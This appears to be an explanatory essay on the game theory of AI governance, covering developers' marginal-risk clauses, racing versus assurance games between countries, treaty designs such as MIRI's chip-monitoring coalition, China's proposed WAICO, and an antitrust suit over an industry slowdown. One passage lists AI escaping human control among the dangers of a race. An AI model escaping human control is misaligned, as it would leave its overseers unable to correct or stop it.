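Some developers' safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let the developer consider deploying unsafe models if competitors push capabilities forward by doing so (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The reasoning is that once one dangerous model is available, a second adds less danger. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set some limits on this. The company would first confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

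A developer in an assurance game would want a clause like this, because it prefers to keep its safeguards only as long as others do. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma might write the same clause as a threat against any rival that relaxes first, or as an excuse prepared in advance. While every rival keeps its safeguards, the developer in the assurance game does too, but the one in the prisoner's dilemma drops its own if it thinks nobody will notice.

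On 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed these clauses with companies that had signed the EU code. It said that a developer could invoke one only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards on evidence and procedure. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* gives a similar account. The Office didn't reject the clauses outright, although it could have argued that one developer's recklessness never justifies another's.

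Its requirement for evidence matters because mistakes can spread. Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance per year of wrongly concluding that a rival has deployed an unsafe model. The chance that at least one makes this mistake within three years is 54%. That developer then relaxes its safeguards, which gives the other four a genuine reason to invoke their own clauses. If better evidence cuts each developer's annual chance of error to 1%, the three-year figure falls to 14%.

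Such evidence is harder to find when developers use models internally. The clauses depend on what competitors deploy, so a developer that suspects a rival of privately using a dangerous model has to guess. They also allow a developer to lower its safeguards to match its rivals but don't require it to raise them. A promise to add a safeguard once three competitors had adopted it would do more to encourage restraint.

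### Does racing hurt the racer?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that governments are also in an assurance game, or at least could be. If so, a treaty would mainly have to reassure them. They define racing as AI policy whose main aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. AGI here means AI that matches the most competent humans at every mental task. Supporters of racing expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other country.

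The argument changes the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma one at a time. The figures show what a country gets in each case.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner's prize is smaller | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
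| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The paper lists several dangers, including AI escaping human control, people misusing the AI they control, and a war to stop a rival from getting AI first. Solving one doesn't remove the others. A race also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

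Winning an AI race may be worth less than it looks, because domination might require a very large lead and a country that falls behind can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. Countries that cooperate can also agree on safety rules, share research and lower the risk of war. This makes the race an assurance game, in which each country does best by cooperating if it expects the others to cooperate too.

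Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to take only the order of the payoffs seriously, but the order shows how much depends on the last stage. They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy once the prize is smaller, which is true only of strict dominance. A country then gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. It would race if it had the slightest doubt that its rival would hold back.

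Whether a country should hold back therefore depends mostly on how much it gains from cooperation. In the last row, it should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that its rival will too. That threshold would rise to two-thirds if cooperation raised the payoff from 3 to only 3.5, and to 83% if it raised the payoff to only 3.2. Countries can't get most of these benefits without verifying each other's actions, so the argument holds only if verification is affordable.

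The argument also implies that fulfilling the duty to secure weights would give a country more reason to race alone. The winner's prize is small partly because poor security lets a rival steal the model. A country with secure laboratories would keep its lead for longer.

A greater shared danger doesn't necessarily produce restraint either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether a catastrophe would be worse than a rival's victory. If it were, "both race" might be worth −2, below the 0 for holding back alone. With the payoffs in the second row, each country would then want to race if the other gave way, and to give way if the other raced. This is the game of chicken, in which both sides try to look as though they will never back down. But with the payoffs in the last row, holding back would be best whatever the rival did. Restraint depends on the prize for racing alone as well as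 the cost of racing together. (If a lone racer is likely to cause the same catastrophe, the danger lowers both.)

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also discuss a proposal by Hendrycks and others for countries to deter racing by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They are undecided about it, partly because better protection against hackers could leave missiles as the only credible threat. Either way, outside punishment would enforce the restraint.

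### The case for deadlock

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think binding agreement on the most advanced AI is close to impossible now. The United States sees no reason to constrain its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China can't accept inspectors who need access to confidential weights and training methods. Both countries see superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a prize that would give the winner an advantage its rivals couldn't match.

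The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue about what is in a country's interest, while Wilkinson and colleagues describe what governments believe. A government acts on the payoffs it believes it faces, even if it is wrong about them. President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Someone who believes that will think the payoffs are those in the first row of the table, so a treaty that would be self-enforcing under the payoffs in the last row would not hold.

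Researchers disagree about whether a race has begun. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that it hadn't, because governments were investing relatively little and researchers still moved freely between countries. They worried that talk of a race would start one. Wilkinson and colleagues describe an intense contest that has already stalled talks.

Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the prize is large. Leicht objects to treating AI governance as a coordination problem with a clever solution. Verification would expose secrets that both powers guard closely, as well as China's smuggled chips. Governments also disagree about how important AI is, and Leicht cites as evidence how little they bargained over their places in the American diffusion rule. Any agreement may also be out of date by the time it is signed, because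 each advance in AI changes what governments want.

On this view, timing would still be a problem even if verification were easy and the parties agreed on how great the danger was. The problem is serious for a detailed treaty but smaller for a short rule that negotiators could revise regularly.

Both accounts expect governments to act after something has gone wrong. Wilkinson and colleagues point to Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis, and recommend preparing draft treaties and emergency powers in advance. Leicht's example is the naval race after the First World War, which ended only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. A crisis could teach governments that they would gain less than they thought if they all raced. It could also convince them that AI is a powerful weapon, which would make winning the race look more valuable. The break-in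 at Hugging Face had produced no global agreement by late November 2026, though it gave European officials an argument for one.

Political change may matter as much as a disaster. Uuk reports that after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of concern about AI, the EU renewed its push for a global pact. Finland and Norway had already proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, with the support of 20 other countries and the EU. Most of these governments have no leading AI developer to restrain, so their support is weak evidence of what the United States or China would accept.

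### Paying countries to join

MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt work on superintelligence until someone can make it safe, has designed a treaty that could take effect without every country joining. Members would stop dangerous AI development and place their advanced chips in monitored data centres. They would also deny non-members chips and chipmaking equipment, and ban imports of non-members' AI services. In return, they could use the coalition's computing power for useful purposes, and poorer members would get help with their costs.

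The import ban is meant to stop careless outsiders from undercutting members. Suppose a developer earns 100 worldwide, the treaty's duties cost it 20, and outsiders who skip those duties take half its customers wherever they can sell. If members make up 70% of the market, the developer earns 70 there and 15 elsewhere, which leaves 65 after paying for the duties. If it left the treaty, it would lose the member market and earn at most 30. But if members make up only 30% of the market, it nets 45 by staying and could earn up to 70 by leaving. The ban therefore protects a large coalition much better than a small one. It also stops paid services more easily than models that anyone can download.

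MIRI accepts that developers may lobby their governments against joining, and that researchers may move abroad. The treaty would forbid members' citizens from helping with banned research anywhere. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chips and other dangerous assets. If any country moved towards superintelligence, whether or not it had joined, the coalition could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or destroying hardware.

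These last measures depend on enforcement, however generous the rewards for joining. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea as a precedent, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons. The sea is still much cleaner if one tanker owner in a hundred cheats, whereas MIRI thinks a single reckless AI project could kill everyone. A treaty against superintelligence would therefore have to stop every violator, and the benefits of access can't guarantee that.

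Heavier penalties only partly solve the problem, because they can also discourage honest countries from joining. Suppose a country gains 10 from membership and loses 7 by carrying out its duties, for a net gain of 3. If there is a 5% chance that inspectors wrongly find an honest member guilty, any penalty above 60 makes joining worse on average than staying out. Suppose also that a secret project is worth 20 and inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it. The penalty must then be above about 44 to deter cheating, so a penalty between 44 and 60 works. If the chance of catching a cheat falls to 30%, the penalty must be above 80, and no penalty can both deter cheats and attract honest members. Better inspection helps by catching more cheats and wrongly accusing fewer honest members.

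Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would require less of its members at first. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would have their models, security and management audited. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. Countries that disagree about the danger could still join, because those that think it is small would not expect a pause.

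A country that joins the treaty willingly may want to leave once the institutes order a pause. Suppose the audits cost a country 2, it sees a 20% chance of a pause that would cost it 30, and membership is worth 10. The expected cost is 8, so it joins. Once the institutes order the pause, staying in costs 30 and is still worth only 10, so the country would do better by leaving. The country with the leading developer would be under the greatest pressure to leave. A conditional treaty therefore needs strong exit rules from the start, although those rules make joining less attractive.

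### A club that asks for less

Countries may also have another club to join, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025 with headquarters in Shanghai. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compare WAICO's design with 14 other international initiatives on AI. Western-led bodies mostly admit countries that share certain values, and concentrate on rights and safety. WAICO would be open to any sovereign state, whatever its values, and would concentrate on helping poorer countries get and use AI.

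Such a club can weaken a safety coalition without opposing it. Suppose a country values the coalition's computing power at 10 and the burden of its duties at 6, for a net gain of 4. If a rival club offers help worth 5 and asks for nothing, the country prefers the rival. The coalition then has to offer more or reduce the burden to less than 5. If countries can belong to both, they have to choose only when the coalition requires its members to refuse trade with outsiders, as MIRI's treaty does.

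WAICO was not much of a rival by June 2026. Guey and colleagues gave its machinery one point out of five because it had a stated purpose and a host city but no defined budget or voting rules. China is also short of advanced chips, so it would find it easier to offer models and training than computing power. MIRI's coalition is supposed to include China from an early stage, and WAICO could then help distribute the benefits. If China stayed outside, WAICO would give other countries an alternative to joining the coalition.

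### When restraint looks like a cartel

Companies could try to restrain themselves without waiting for governments, but competition law may be an obstacle. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, arguing that this was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

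The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". But senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement in July describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If these employees are right, companies would find it harder to slow down alone, as the plaintiffs allow, than to slow down together.

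In an assurance game, companies could in theory hold back without an agreement if each could see that the others were holding back too. In practice they would have to tell one another, and the lawsuit cites an exchange of public statements as evidence of a deal. Marginal-risk clauses could draw the same complaint, since each is a public statement of how a company will respond to its competitors. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, and OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the work didn't have to wait for one.

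A lawsuit is only an allegation, and a court may well decide that agreeing with an essay is not a contract. But the legal risk grows if companies add the incentives needed to keep everyone to the restraint. US courts have long been suspicious of competitors who jointly cut off a rival, so developers who together withheld safety alerts or computing power from a company that refused to slow down could face more legal risk than developers who only talked.

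A government or a customer can refuse an unsafe model without any agreement among developers. The plaintiffs in an antitrust lawsuit against four AI developers don't oppose companies asking Congress, the White House or a federal agency for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Developers may therefore be free to lobby for a common limit that they couldn't agree on among themselves without legal risk.
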